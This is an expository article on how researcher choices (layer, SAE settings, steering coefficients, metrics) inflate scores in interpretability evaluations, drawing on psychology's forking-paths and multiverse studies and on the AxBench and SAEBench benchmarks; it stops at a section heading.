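# Estimating effective researcher degrees of freedom in interpretability evaluation pipelines

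## What are researcher degrees of freedom in an interpretability evaluation?

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in the design, analysis or reporting of a study that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. The term comes from psychology, where *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used it for decisions such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which control variables to include. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, rather than only observing what they output. Much of this work ends in a score, such as a rating of how well a method finds or controls a concept inside a language model, and researchers have the same freedom in the many small decisions that lead to it.

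If researchers make these decisions after seeing how each option does on the test suite, their published score will tend to be too high. The size of the overestimate depends on how many options they tried, how similar the options were and how noisy the score is. An estimate of the effective degrees of freedom combines the number and similarity of the options into a single figure.

### One evaluation from start to finish

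Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can make a language model write about the Golden Gate Bridge by changing its internal state. She starts by choosing a model and a layer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Her choice of layer could affect the result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) discusses a test of controlling a model's output language in which one method scored 84.5 and another scored 42.3. The selected setting used layer 20 for the first method and layer 25 for the second, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the layer.

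Next she needs a way to find the bridge in the activations. She takes a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. Researchers call these directions features. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

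‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises feature strength, which pushes most features to zero. The number of entries in h is the dictionary width. Someone had to choose the width, the penalty λ and the architecture variant, and an SAE trained with other settings would have learned different features.

Then she picks a feature. She can go by its description, which usually comes from autointerpretability, in which a language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes down what they have in common. She can also use labelled examples to pick the feature that best separates passages about the bridge from the rest. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *AXBENCH*, their benchmark of steering methods. Both are reasonable, and they can lead to different features.

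To steer the model, she adds the feature's direction w, multiplied by a steering coefficient α, to the activations while the model generates text, so that x becomes x + αw. If α is too small, steering has little effect, and if it is too large, the model stops doing what the user asked. In every method that Wu and colleagues tested, stronger steering made the answers follow the instruction less well. She also has to choose whether to add to the feature or clamp it to a fixed value.

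She also has to choose the instructions for the model, their template and the maximum answer length. A second language model then judges the answers. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 1.33. Finally, she averages the scores over the test items (here, concepts and instructions) and reports one number.

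Other interpretability evaluations also leave choices to the researcher. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the text, such as its sentiment. Barez and colleagues describe researchers using probes to test whether they could extract syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer. The choices in a probing evaluation include the layer, the training examples, how to combine token scores into one score per passage, and the threshold above which the probe counts as having found the property.

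The autointerpretability score measures how well a description predicts when its feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of it. In simulation, a scoring model reads the description and predicts the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. In detection, the model sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Fuzzing applies detection to marked tokens within a passage, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the target concept. Besides the metric, a researcher chooses the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description and, in effect, the wording of the description.

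### Configurations, queries and adaptive choices

*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) uses "researcher degree of freedom" for a single choice made during a study and lists 34 types, from vague hypotheses to selective reporting. The word "defensibly" in the definition keeps the list of options finite by excluding choices no reviewer would accept, such as a steering coefficient of a billion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies a practical test of defensibility to circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that produces a given behaviour, by including only options from published implementations.

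A configuration is one setting of every open choice in the pipeline (Mahale calls this a "specification"). The menu is the set of configurations that the researcher could have listed before seeing any test results, and its nominal count is the number of configurations in it. If the only open choices are the layer and the steering coefficient, with five layers and four coefficients to pick from, the nominal count is 5 × 4 = 20. A query is one evaluation of a configuration on the test suite, provided the researcher sees the result. A run that crashes before it prints a score is not a query.

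A choice is adaptive if it depends on the results of earlier queries to the same test suite. Suppose a researcher steers at layer 10, gets a poor score, gets a better one at layer 20, and from then on varies only the coefficient at layer 20. Her choices depend on the results even if she makes only five queries and leaves most of the available options untried. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, points out that traditional statistical theory assumes the analysis is selected independently of the data, and that the same dependence arises when several studies share one dataset. A public benchmark is a shared dataset of this kind, so a team that picks a layer based on a rival's result on it has made an adaptive choice, even if it has run no queries itself.

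The number of analyses a researcher runs can understate her freedom. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) describe a data scientist, Bob, looking for genes linked to weight loss. He has 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. After looking at the average gene activity, he chooses one measure, drops the half of the genes with low activity, and computes 1,000 correlations. Russo and Zou still count 6,000 candidate gene-measure pairs, because a different dataset could have led him to any of them. The analyses a researcher would have run had the data come out differently are called forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the argument that, because of these paths, data-dependent choices can invalidate a p-value even if the researcher runs only one test.

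### Tuning on separate data

Some tuning is necessary, because a method such as steering gets an unfairly low score if its coefficient is badly chosen. Whether tuning is a problem depends on which data the researcher looks at when choosing the settings.

Wu and colleagues handled the steering coefficient well. For each concept, they sampled ten instructions and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. They then selected the best strength on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five, so the luck that helped a strength win on the first set doesn't carry over to the reported score. Russo and Zou prove that if a choice is statistically independent of the reported scores, it adds no bias to them, however many options the researcher tried. With only five instructions to select on, she may well pick a mediocre strength, which would lower the method's reported score.

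Another part of the same benchmark tests how well methods detect concepts in text. To turn continuous detection scores into yes or no answers, Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 (a measure that combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of true cases found) and reported F1 at that threshold. They don't mention separate data for choosing the threshold when they describe this step. If they used the same examples for both, the reported F1 is somewhat too high. This probably affects the ranking of methods less than the absolute values, because they treated every method the same way.

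Splitting the data into a tuning half and a reporting half protects the score only if the researcher bases no choices on the reporting half. If she sees a disappointing final score, tries another layer and scores again on the same half, she has turned the reporting half into tuning data.

### How much the best of twenty exaggerates

Suppose the 20 configurations on the earlier menu are equally good, and each would pass 60% of an unlimited supply of fresh test items. Because the suite is finite, each measured score differs from 0.60 by a random error. With 600 pass-or-fail items, the standard error, or typical size of that error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02. Suppose also that the 20 errors are independent and normally distributed.

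The researcher runs all 20 configurations and reports the highest score. The expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution is

K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve, Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, and the integral runs over all x. It is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for the whole ranking. For K = 20 the integral comes to 1.87. The best of the 20 scores is therefore 0.60 + 1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.637 on average, about 0.037 too high. This is the best-of-K exaggeration.

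All 20 numbers are honest measurements, but if the researcher reran the winner on 600 fresh items, she would get 0.60 on average. This gap between the score on a reused suite and the expected score on fresh items of the same kind is called adaptive overfitting. A reader who sees only the winning score and its standard error cannot detect it. For a single configuration picked in advance, noise alone produces an excess of 1.87 standard errors or more only about 3% of the time, so 0.637 looks like decent evidence of a real improvement over 0.60.

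Comparisons are most distorted when one method gets more tries than the other. If the researcher gives her own method 20 tries and the baseline one, her method gains a 0.037 advantage from the extra tries alone. If both get 20 tries under the same conditions, both scores are too high by the same amount on average, and the difference between them is correct.

Real evaluations depart from the assumptions in ways that usually reduce the inflation from picking the best configuration. Configurations that share test items also share part of their noise, so 20 tries are equivalent to fewer than 20 independent ones. Some configurations are also truly better than others, and when one is clearly better, its top score depends less on luck.

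### Three meanings of "effective"

An effective number of tries is the number of independent tries that would produce the same error, or the same exaggeration, as the researchers' correlated tries. The choice between error and exaggeration matters because people can use "effective degrees of freedom" to mean three different quantities.

The risk of false positives from researcher degrees of freedom can be expressed as an equivalent number of independent tests. With K independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect anywhere, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^K. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who used four common freedoms together and found a false positive at the 5% level in 60.7% of the samples, which is equivalent to about 18 tests. The equivalent number depends on the significance level. For the same practices, they report rates of 81.5% at the 10%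 level and 21.5% at the 1% level, which correspond to about 16 and 24 tests.

Russo and Zou instead measure how much information the choice of reported configuration carries about the noise in the test scores. This is the mutual information I, which is zero if the choice doesn't depend on the noise. They show that the bias, in either direction, is at most σ√(2I), where σ is the standard error, provided the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They call this bound "a quantitative measure of researcher degrees of freedom". Picking the best of 20 equally good configurations uses ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the bound is 2.45 standard errors, or 0.049, somewhat above the true exaggeration of 0.037.

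The size of the exaggeration can also be used directly as the measure. Leaderboard readers care about it most, and it can be converted back into a number of tries. For example, a score that is too high by 0.023, with a standard error of 0.02, is exaggerated as much as the best of five tries would be on average.

For independent tries of equal true quality, all three quantities follow from K.

| Tries (K) | Chance of a false positive at the 5% level | Information used (nats) | Exaggeration in standard errors | Exaggeration at a standard error of 0.02 |
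|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.6 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.0 | 1.87 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.6 | 2.51 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.24 | 0.065 |

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of tries. Going from 20 tries to 1,000 adds less than 0.03 to the score, so a rough count is enough to estimate it. The chance of a false positive is much more sensitive to the count at the low end, where it rises from 5% with one try to 64% with 20.

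The three quantities may differ outside this simple case. If one of the 20 configurations has a true score of 0.70 and the other 19 stay at 0.60, the better one wins almost every time. The information used drops below 0.05 nats and the exaggeration below 0.001, so by either measure the researcher has effectively made barely more than one try. Russo and Zou found the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, where the bias fell as the one real signal grew stronger. But if the researcher also tests each of the other 19 configurations for an improvement over 0.60, her chance of at least one false positive is still 62%.

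A researcher's choice of configuration can depend on the noise without exaggerating the reported score. A cautious researcher might run 21 equally good configurations and report the one with the median score. Her choice depends on the noise as completely as picking the highest score would, and it carries ln 21 ≈ 3.0 nats of information about the noise. If the noise is symmetric, the score she reports is still right on average.

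## What did psychology learn when it counted analytic choices?

The 60.7% false-positive rate that Simmons and colleagues reported comes from simulated experiments in which there was nothing to find. For each scenario, the computer drew 15,000 samples with 20 participants per group, and every score came from the same normal distribution. A simulated researcher then looked for a difference between the groups at the 5% level, with up to four freedoms:

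- She measures two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, and tests each of them and their average.
- She tests after 20 participants per group and, if the result isn't significant, adds 10 per group and tests again.
- She tests without gender, with an adjustment for gender, and with an interaction between gender and treatment (which lets the treatment work differently for men and women).
- She runs three conditions instead of two, and tests each pair as well as the trend across all three.

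| Freedoms used | Analyses available | False-positive rate | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 3 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| Adding participants | 2 | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| Gender | 3 | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Three conditions | 4 | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| Outcomes and participants | 6 | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| Outcomes, participants and gender | 18 | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four | 72 | 60.7% | 18.2 |

The rates come from Simmons and colleagues. In the combined rows, the number of analyses is the product of the numbers of options. The last column gives the K for which 1 − 0.95^K equals the rate.

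No single freedom pushes the false-positive rate above 13%, so a researcher could easily think each one harmless. The 72 analyses are equivalent to only about 18 independent tests, because they reuse the same participants and overlapping measurements. Multiplying the equivalent numbers of tests for the four separate freedoms gives about 19, close to the 18 from simulating all four together. At the 10% significance level both figures are 16, and at the 1% level the product is 27 and the simulation gives 24. Researchers may therefore be able to estimate a combined total from choices studied one at a time, at least when the choices concern different parts of the experiment, as they do here. For two choices that do much the same thing, such as two rules for removing outliers, the product would overestimate the total.

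Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to prove something impossible. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. Their full account of the study shows that they had tested 34 students, dropped a third song from the report, asked about a dozen questions and checked for significance roughly every ten participants.

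Simmons and colleagues preferred disclosure to demanding a stricter significance level from researchers who had more choices. They rejected the stricter level because nobody knows which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding, and because the rule for adjusting would itself be open to choice. Their objection applies to any estimate of effective degrees of freedom, because making one requires quantifying something the researcher usually hasn't recorded.

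The 60.7% false-positive rate applies to a simulated researcher who uses all four freedoms every time and never studies a real effect. The simulations don't measure how often actual psychologists work this way. Even so, Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the simulations as a sign of a high risk, or even a high rate, of false positives in the published literature. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results, but this is evidence about only one of the four freedoms.

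### Why one test can be too many

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, put the argument about forking paths into symbols. They write y for the data, T for a test and φ for all the choices that go into it, and they distinguish four procedures:

- T(y): there is only one possible test.
- T(y; φ): there are many possible tests, and the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
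- T(y; φ(y)): she runs one test, but she would have run a different one on different data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): she runs many tests and reports the best.

They believe researchers mostly do T(y; φ(y)). When critics point this out, researchers hear an accusation of fishing for the best result and reply that they ran only one test. That may be true, but a p-value describes how often a procedure would give such an extreme result on other data, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with those data.

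In Gelman's *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a researcher notices a striking pattern among men but not among women and tests only the men. Suppose there is no effect in either group and she always tests the group with the larger difference. Her single test is significant whenever at least one of the two would have been, so her false positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if she had run both tests. If she had picked the group by a rule unrelated to the differences, the rate would have stayed at 5%. A rule that only partly favours the larger difference gives a rate between the two. She has two groups to choose from in every case, but the effective number of tries depends on her selection rule, which she has probably never written down.

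A researcher may not even be aware of having a rule for choosing her analysis. Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women near peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colours and defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. They said they had planned to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. In the same year and the same journal, another team studying fertility and voting compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Given its data, each team could see its own choice as the natural one.

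This makes the count hard to observe. A complete log of a researcher's runs would show how many configurations she tried, but not what she would have tried if the first result had looked different. Complete logs are also rare. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed nine scientists about a published study of theirs and read their analysis scripts, not all of which kept the full history. Of the instances in which the scientists explained why they had run alternative analyses, 45% were searches for a better-looking result, 30% followed a breakdown in the original plan, and only 9% were systematic comparisons of all reasonable options. The sample is small, consists mostly of junior researchers and can't establish how common any of this is, but it suggests that much of the exploration goes unrecorded.

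A researcher can insist that she would have done the same analysis on any data. Gelman and Loken find this implausible if she didn't register the analysis in advance, especially when other researchers made different choices in similar studies in the same subfield. Those choices are useful for counting because they are evidence of the options she had, though they don't prove that she would have switched to them.

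Gelman and Loken conclude that the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, not that the findings are false. They add that multiplicity would be a much smaller problem if the real differences and samples were large and the measurements were precise.

### Listing the options

Researchers later tried to list the available choices. The checklist by Wicherts and colleagues sorts 34 types of choice by the phase of the study: 2 in forming the hypothesis, 7 in design, 4 in data collection, 15 in analysis and 6 in reporting. These are kinds of decision, so the number of possible configurations can't be calculated from the total of 34. A single entry can cover many options. For example, an experiment with three conditions can be analyzed in seven ways: using all three, using any of the three pairs, or merging any two and comparing them with the third.

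The checklist is mainly used to test whether a preregistration, a plan filed before the study, rules out the choices. Wicherts and colleagues want such a plan to be specific, precise and exhaustive. "We will measure anxiety with this scale" leaves open how to score the scale, and unless the plan includes the word "only", the researcher can add a second measure later. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* turned 29 of the 34 items into a scoring protocol and left out the five about reporting, which can't be judged from a plan.

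Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, moved from types of choice to full combinations of choices. Researchers have to clean, code and filter raw data before analysis, and each combination of reasonable decisions produces a different dataset. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on all of these datasets and reports every result. Steegen and colleagues applied this method to the study of fertility and politics that Gelman and Loken had also criticised. According to the summary in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022), the claimed effect was highly sensitive to the choices, most of all to the definition of "single". Steegen and colleagues' multiverses had 120 to 210 specifications, while later ones contain thousands or even billions.

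A specification curve, introduced by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, displays the same kind of information by plotting the estimates from all configurations in order of size. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) describe a hypothesis test on the results of all specifications that can accompany the curve, carried out by randomisation or by bootstrapping (resampling the data). In the randomisation version, the researcher shuffles the treatment labels so that no real effect can remain, reruns every configuration on the shuffled data, and repeats this many times. If 40% of the configurations are significant on the real data, and only one shuffle in a hundred reaches 40%, chance is a poor explanation for the curve. The configurations are as strongly correlated on shuffled data as they would be if there were no effect, so the test accounts for the correlation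 and the researcher doesn't need to calculate an effective number of tries.

The size of the curve is simply however many specifications the researcher lists, and the test says nothing about those she left out.

### Carp's 6,912 pipelines

The most detailed early count came from brain imaging, where software must process scans heavily before anyone can interpret them. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) took one published experiment, in which 13 people tried to stop themselves from pressing a button, and listed ten processing and modelling steps for which the literature offered more than one strategy. Six steps had two options, three had three and one had four, which makes 2⁶ × 3³ × 4 = 6,912 pipelines. He applied five corrections for multiple comparisons to the results of each pipeline, which produced 34,560 maps of significant brain activity.

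Of the brain's voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain), 90.3% showed significant activity in at least one map, and none did in every map. A researcher who wanted to find activity in a particular region, or to find none, could nearly always have done so. The five corrections all aimed at a 5% error rate for the whole brain, yet the median share of significant voxels ranged from 0.16% with the strictest to 12.8% with the most liberal.

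Some results were nonetheless stable across pipelines, which counting the pipelines alone would not have shown. The peak voxels in three regions, including one that earlier work had linked to inhibition, were significant in at least 77% of the maps, and Carp concluded that the original study's findings largely held up.

His nominal count also depends heavily on how finely he divided each step. He allowed three targets for aligning brains to a common template, while a survey of published studies had found at least ten. Using ten would raise the number of pipelines from 6,912 to 23,040 without adding a new decision. Many of the added pipelines would presumably give results close to those of the original ones. Nominal counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless their authors divided the options equally finely.

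Carp stressed that flexibility raises the false-positive rate only if researchers report selectively. He knew of no evidence that brain-imaging researchers did, though he pointed to good evidence of selective reporting in clinical trials. His count of 6,912 measures the flexibility available to researchers and leaves open how much of it they used.

### Many teams, one dataset

Giving many researchers the same data is another way to find out which options they consider defensible. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players of colour. According to *ForkSCOPE*, the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for these players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Liu and colleagues add that neither the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise nor the peer-rated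 quality of their work explained the variation.

*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same with brain scans. They gave 70 teams scans of 108 people and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in specific regions. No two teams chose the same workflow, and their conclusions differed.

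Breznau and colleagues (2022) went further and tried to trace differences in results to analytic choices. They had 73 teams test whether immigration lowers public support for social policies, then coded the decisions in each team's work. The coded decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, as *ForkSCOPE* reports, and more than 95% remained unexplained.

This makes it hard to reconstruct the available analytic choices from methods sections. The missing variance may come from choices too small for anyone to record, or from recorded choices that matter only in combination with others. In either case, a list of the recorded choices is a poor guide to how much the results can vary. A multiverse built from such a list will probably be too narrow, even with thousands of configurations.

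### When the extra options are bad ones

A multiverse can also be too wide. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that options belong in the same multiverse only if the choice between them is truly arbitrary, and that most multiverse analyses don't justify treating it as arbitrary. Options that look interchangeable may measure different things, estimate different effects or differ in precision. If one option is clearly better, including the other adds error that looks like uncertainty.

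Adding a few poor analytic options can quickly make a sound result look fragile. Suppose ten sound pipelines all detect a real effect. Adding a decision between a good measure and one so noisy that it never detects anything gives 20 pipelines, half of which find the effect. After three such decisions there are 80, and only one in eight finds it. A reader would call the result fragile, although the evidence has not changed. Padding the set can also make a result look more robust than it is, for example by including a hundred near-copies of a pipeline that happens to work.

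*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (Heyman et al., 2025) accepts that an analyst can add or omit pathways selectively. It proposes that independent raters judge which options are equivalent, and that the multiverse contain those that pass. This guards against a single analyst with an interest in the outcome, but not against a habit that the whole field shares. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) observes that researchers' choices are often defensible on methodological grounds but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. If theory can't determine which option is better, the raters will be relying on convention.

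The objection matters less for best-of-K exaggeration than for a multiverse, because a poor option rarely gives the highest score unless it is also very noisy.

### From psychology to software and machine learning

Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, applied the method to a study that Cassee had co-written. The original study was about how code reviews change after a project adopts continuous integration, which tests every code change automatically. Its analysis compared a trend line fitted to the months before adoption with one fitted to the months after, to detect a jump or a change of slope. Cassee and Feldt found nine decisions with at least one equally defensible alternative, such as how many months to include. Combining the options gave 3,072 pipelines.

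Only six of these reproduced the published result, and each of the nine decisions could overturn it. The options were realistic. Among 14 software studies that used the same statistical method, half analysed 24 periods of 30 days, while others used anything from 12 monthly periods to 511 daily ones, usually with little or no justification.

The figure of six out of 3,072 needs careful interpretation. Cassee and Feldt picked this type of study because it was known to leave researchers a lot of freedom, so their result is a poor guide to software research in general. The original study also tested four hypotheses, and the more findings a pipeline has to match, the fewer pipelines will match all of them, even if most agree on any one finding.

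In machine learning, many choices are continuous, so the possible analyses can't be counted by multiplying the number of options for each choice. Bell and colleagues instead run a modest number of configurations and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried configurations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then run the configurations that would most reduce the total uncertainty, refit the model and repeat. Ordinary tuning tries configurations where the score looks highest. In a small example with two settings, tuning suggested a single good region, while the exploratory search found that this region was part of a long plateau. A tuning log is therefore a biased sample of the possible configurations, with too many close to the best-scoring one.

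Their first case study concerned a dispute over two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Earlier researchers had claimed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum outperforms the newer Adam. Others had replied that the advantage disappears once Adam's ε, a small constant meant to prevent numerical problems, is also tuned. Bell and colleagues varied ε and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) over 96 planned configurations of one image classifier. SGD performed better across a broad middle range of learning rates, while Adam performed better at lower rates and, less certainly, at the highest. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two optimisers, and ε for practically none.

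These two choices act almost like a single choice. Someone who tried ten values of each would have a nominal count of 100, but on this evidence most of the real variation would be between ten groups of near-identical configurations. Training runs within a group could still differ through random noise, and picking the best run would exploit that noise.

### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability researchers can run every configuration on the same subject. Psychologists can't, because each condition can change how a participant responds to the next, whereas a language model returns to exactly the same state after every run. With enough compute, a researcher can score every layer, threshold and prompt template on the same items and measure how strongly the scores correlate. Simmons and colleagues had to assume a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes. The ease of rerunning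 a model also makes it easy to try a great many configurations before publishing one.

But repeated runs on the same items don't remove the noise they introduce. If a suite happens to contain concepts that suit layer 20, layer 20 will look good in every run. Only new concepts or prompts can correct this, and they are often easier to obtain than new human participants.

A steering score of 0.637 also usually comes without a null hypothesis or a p-value, so there may be no false positives to count, and psychology's 60.7% false-positive rate has no direct equivalent. Researchers can sometimes construct a null hypothesis, such as that two methods are equally good or that a probe does no better than it would with shuffled labels. The randomisation test for specification curves would then work much as it does in psychology. But beating shuffled labels is a weak test, and for most readers of a benchmark,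 exaggerated scores matter more than the risk of a false positive.

The checklists also need rewriting. Wicherts and colleagues designed theirs for significance tests on human participants, so it covers blinding and random assignment but not the choice of layer or dictionary width.

Gelman and Loken's problem remains, but researchers can measure it in one common situation, when they select a configuration by an explicit rule such as taking the layer with the highest F1. They can resample the test suite many times, apply the rule to each version and record which layer it picks. The spread of those picks shows which paths they would have taken on other data. This doesn't work if they chose the layer by judgement from a plot, because there is no rule to rerun.

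## How many ways are there to run the same interpretability evaluation?

Published evaluations contain the entries that an interpretability checklist would need, and most of these entries come from two test suites. AxBench (Wu et al.) compares methods for steering a model and for detecting concepts in text. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) evaluates sparse autoencoders.

### Two suites and a grid of 90 SAEs

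Wu and colleagues ran AxBench at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both are open language models from Google, with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each of the four sites has 500 concepts, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with descriptions written by language models.

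For each concept, the steering test uses 14 steering factors and ten instructions from the public Alpaca-Eval collection, five for choosing the factor and five for reporting the score. Responses run to at most 128 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini gives the three ratings, each from 0 to 2. The steering coefficient is the factor times the highest natural activation recorded for that concept's direction.

For one method at one site, this takes 500 × 10 × 14 = 70,000 responses. The reported score rests on 2,500 of them.

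SAEBench has eight metrics. Three of them have a setting that the researcher must choose.

| Metric | What it measures | Data or task | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations | Ordinary text | – |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a feature predicts when it is active | Passages with and without the feature | – |
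| Sparse probing | How well a probe finds a concept from only k features | Labelled concepts, such as sentiment | k = 1, 2 or 5 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact leaves related facts alone | For example, the country and language of Paris | – |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature fails where a more specific one has taken over | First letters of words | – |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes one kind of knowledge only | Biology questions, with other subjects as a check | – |
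| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting N features removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | For example, gender in a classifier of professions | N = 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting N features harms only the intended class | Probes for several classes | The same six values of N |

One SAE therefore gets at least 5 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 20 scores. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge them into one because any weighting would be arbitrary. This is reasonable, but it lets a researcher choose any of the 20 as the main result. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, came out best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity, but did worse than two rival designs on reconstruction.

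The choice of SAE adds more options. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs in seven architectures and three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features). Their sparsity, measured as the average number of features active on a token (L0), ranged from 20 to 1,000. They were trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The team also evaluated existing SAEs with up to a million features from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

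Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained a tidier grid of 90 SAEs, covering three models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. Each SAE has about 16,000 features, and all the SAEs for a given model use the same layer. They scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench and its steering with the AxBench procedure, cut down to 100 concepts and six steering factors. The two scores agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of about 0.30), so a researcher who picks an SAE by its interpretability score will often choose a different one from a researcher who picks by steering score.

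### Which choices use up the test set

Only some of these choices can exaggerate a score. It depends on how the researcher settled them:

- **Tuned on held-out items.** The steering factor in AxBench is an example.
- **Chosen by the reported score.** The researcher compares options on the test suite and publishes the winner's score from the same comparison.
- **Inherited as a default.** Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had pretrained SAEs, and took their layers from sites with published feature descriptions.
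- **Fixed by an argument.** Karvonen and colleagues focus on deleting 20 features because a person can inspect that many by hand.

Choosing by the reported score favours options that scored well on the test items by chance. Tuning on held-out items avoids this, as does choosing on the basis of an argument or using most defaults, because these choices don't depend on the test results.

A default setting is chosen by the reported score if somebody picked it because it scored well on the same suite. In AxBench, SAEs steered Gemma-2-2B slightly better at layer 10 (0.177) than at layer 20 (0.151). Researchers who adopt layer 10 for this reason and then test a new SAE method on the same 500 concepts are choosing the layer by the reported score. They would not be doing so if they copied layer 10 from a study on unrelated data.

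AxBench allows 14 factors for each of 500 concepts, so there are 14⁵⁰⁰ ways to assign them. These choices don't inflate the score because the factors are chosen on one split of the data and scored on another. The split doesn't protect against other choices, though. If researchers run the whole benchmark on ten layers and keep the best result, they are still using the reported score to choose the layer, which can inflate it.

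Published papers also contain choices that are hard to classify. Wu and colleagues tuned their training settings on ten concepts that overlap with the 500 they report, and the listed options give 192 combinations for the linear probe on the smaller model. The overlap could hardly affect the average score, since ten concepts are 2% of the total. Even if tuning raised their scores by 0.1, the average would rise by only 0.002.

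Researchers can also justify a choice after seeing results. Wu and colleagues noticed in trial runs that the decoding strategy (the rule for picking each next word) could affect steering scores. They kept the default, without the repetition penalties that other steering researchers often add, arguing that ordinary users do the same. This is a good argument, but they had seen some scores before they made it. To classify such a choice, we would need to know whether they would have argued differently if the scores had come out the other way.

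Wang and colleagues' study is probably an example of choosing by score. They rank each SAE's features by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. They then divide the features into tiers, test how well each tier steers the model, and keep the best tier for each SAE. If they reported scores from the same test they used to pick the tier, some of their 52.52% average improvement over an earlier selection method is due to luck. How much would depend on how many tiers they compared and whether they gave the earlier method as many tries.

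### A menu of 174,720 configurations

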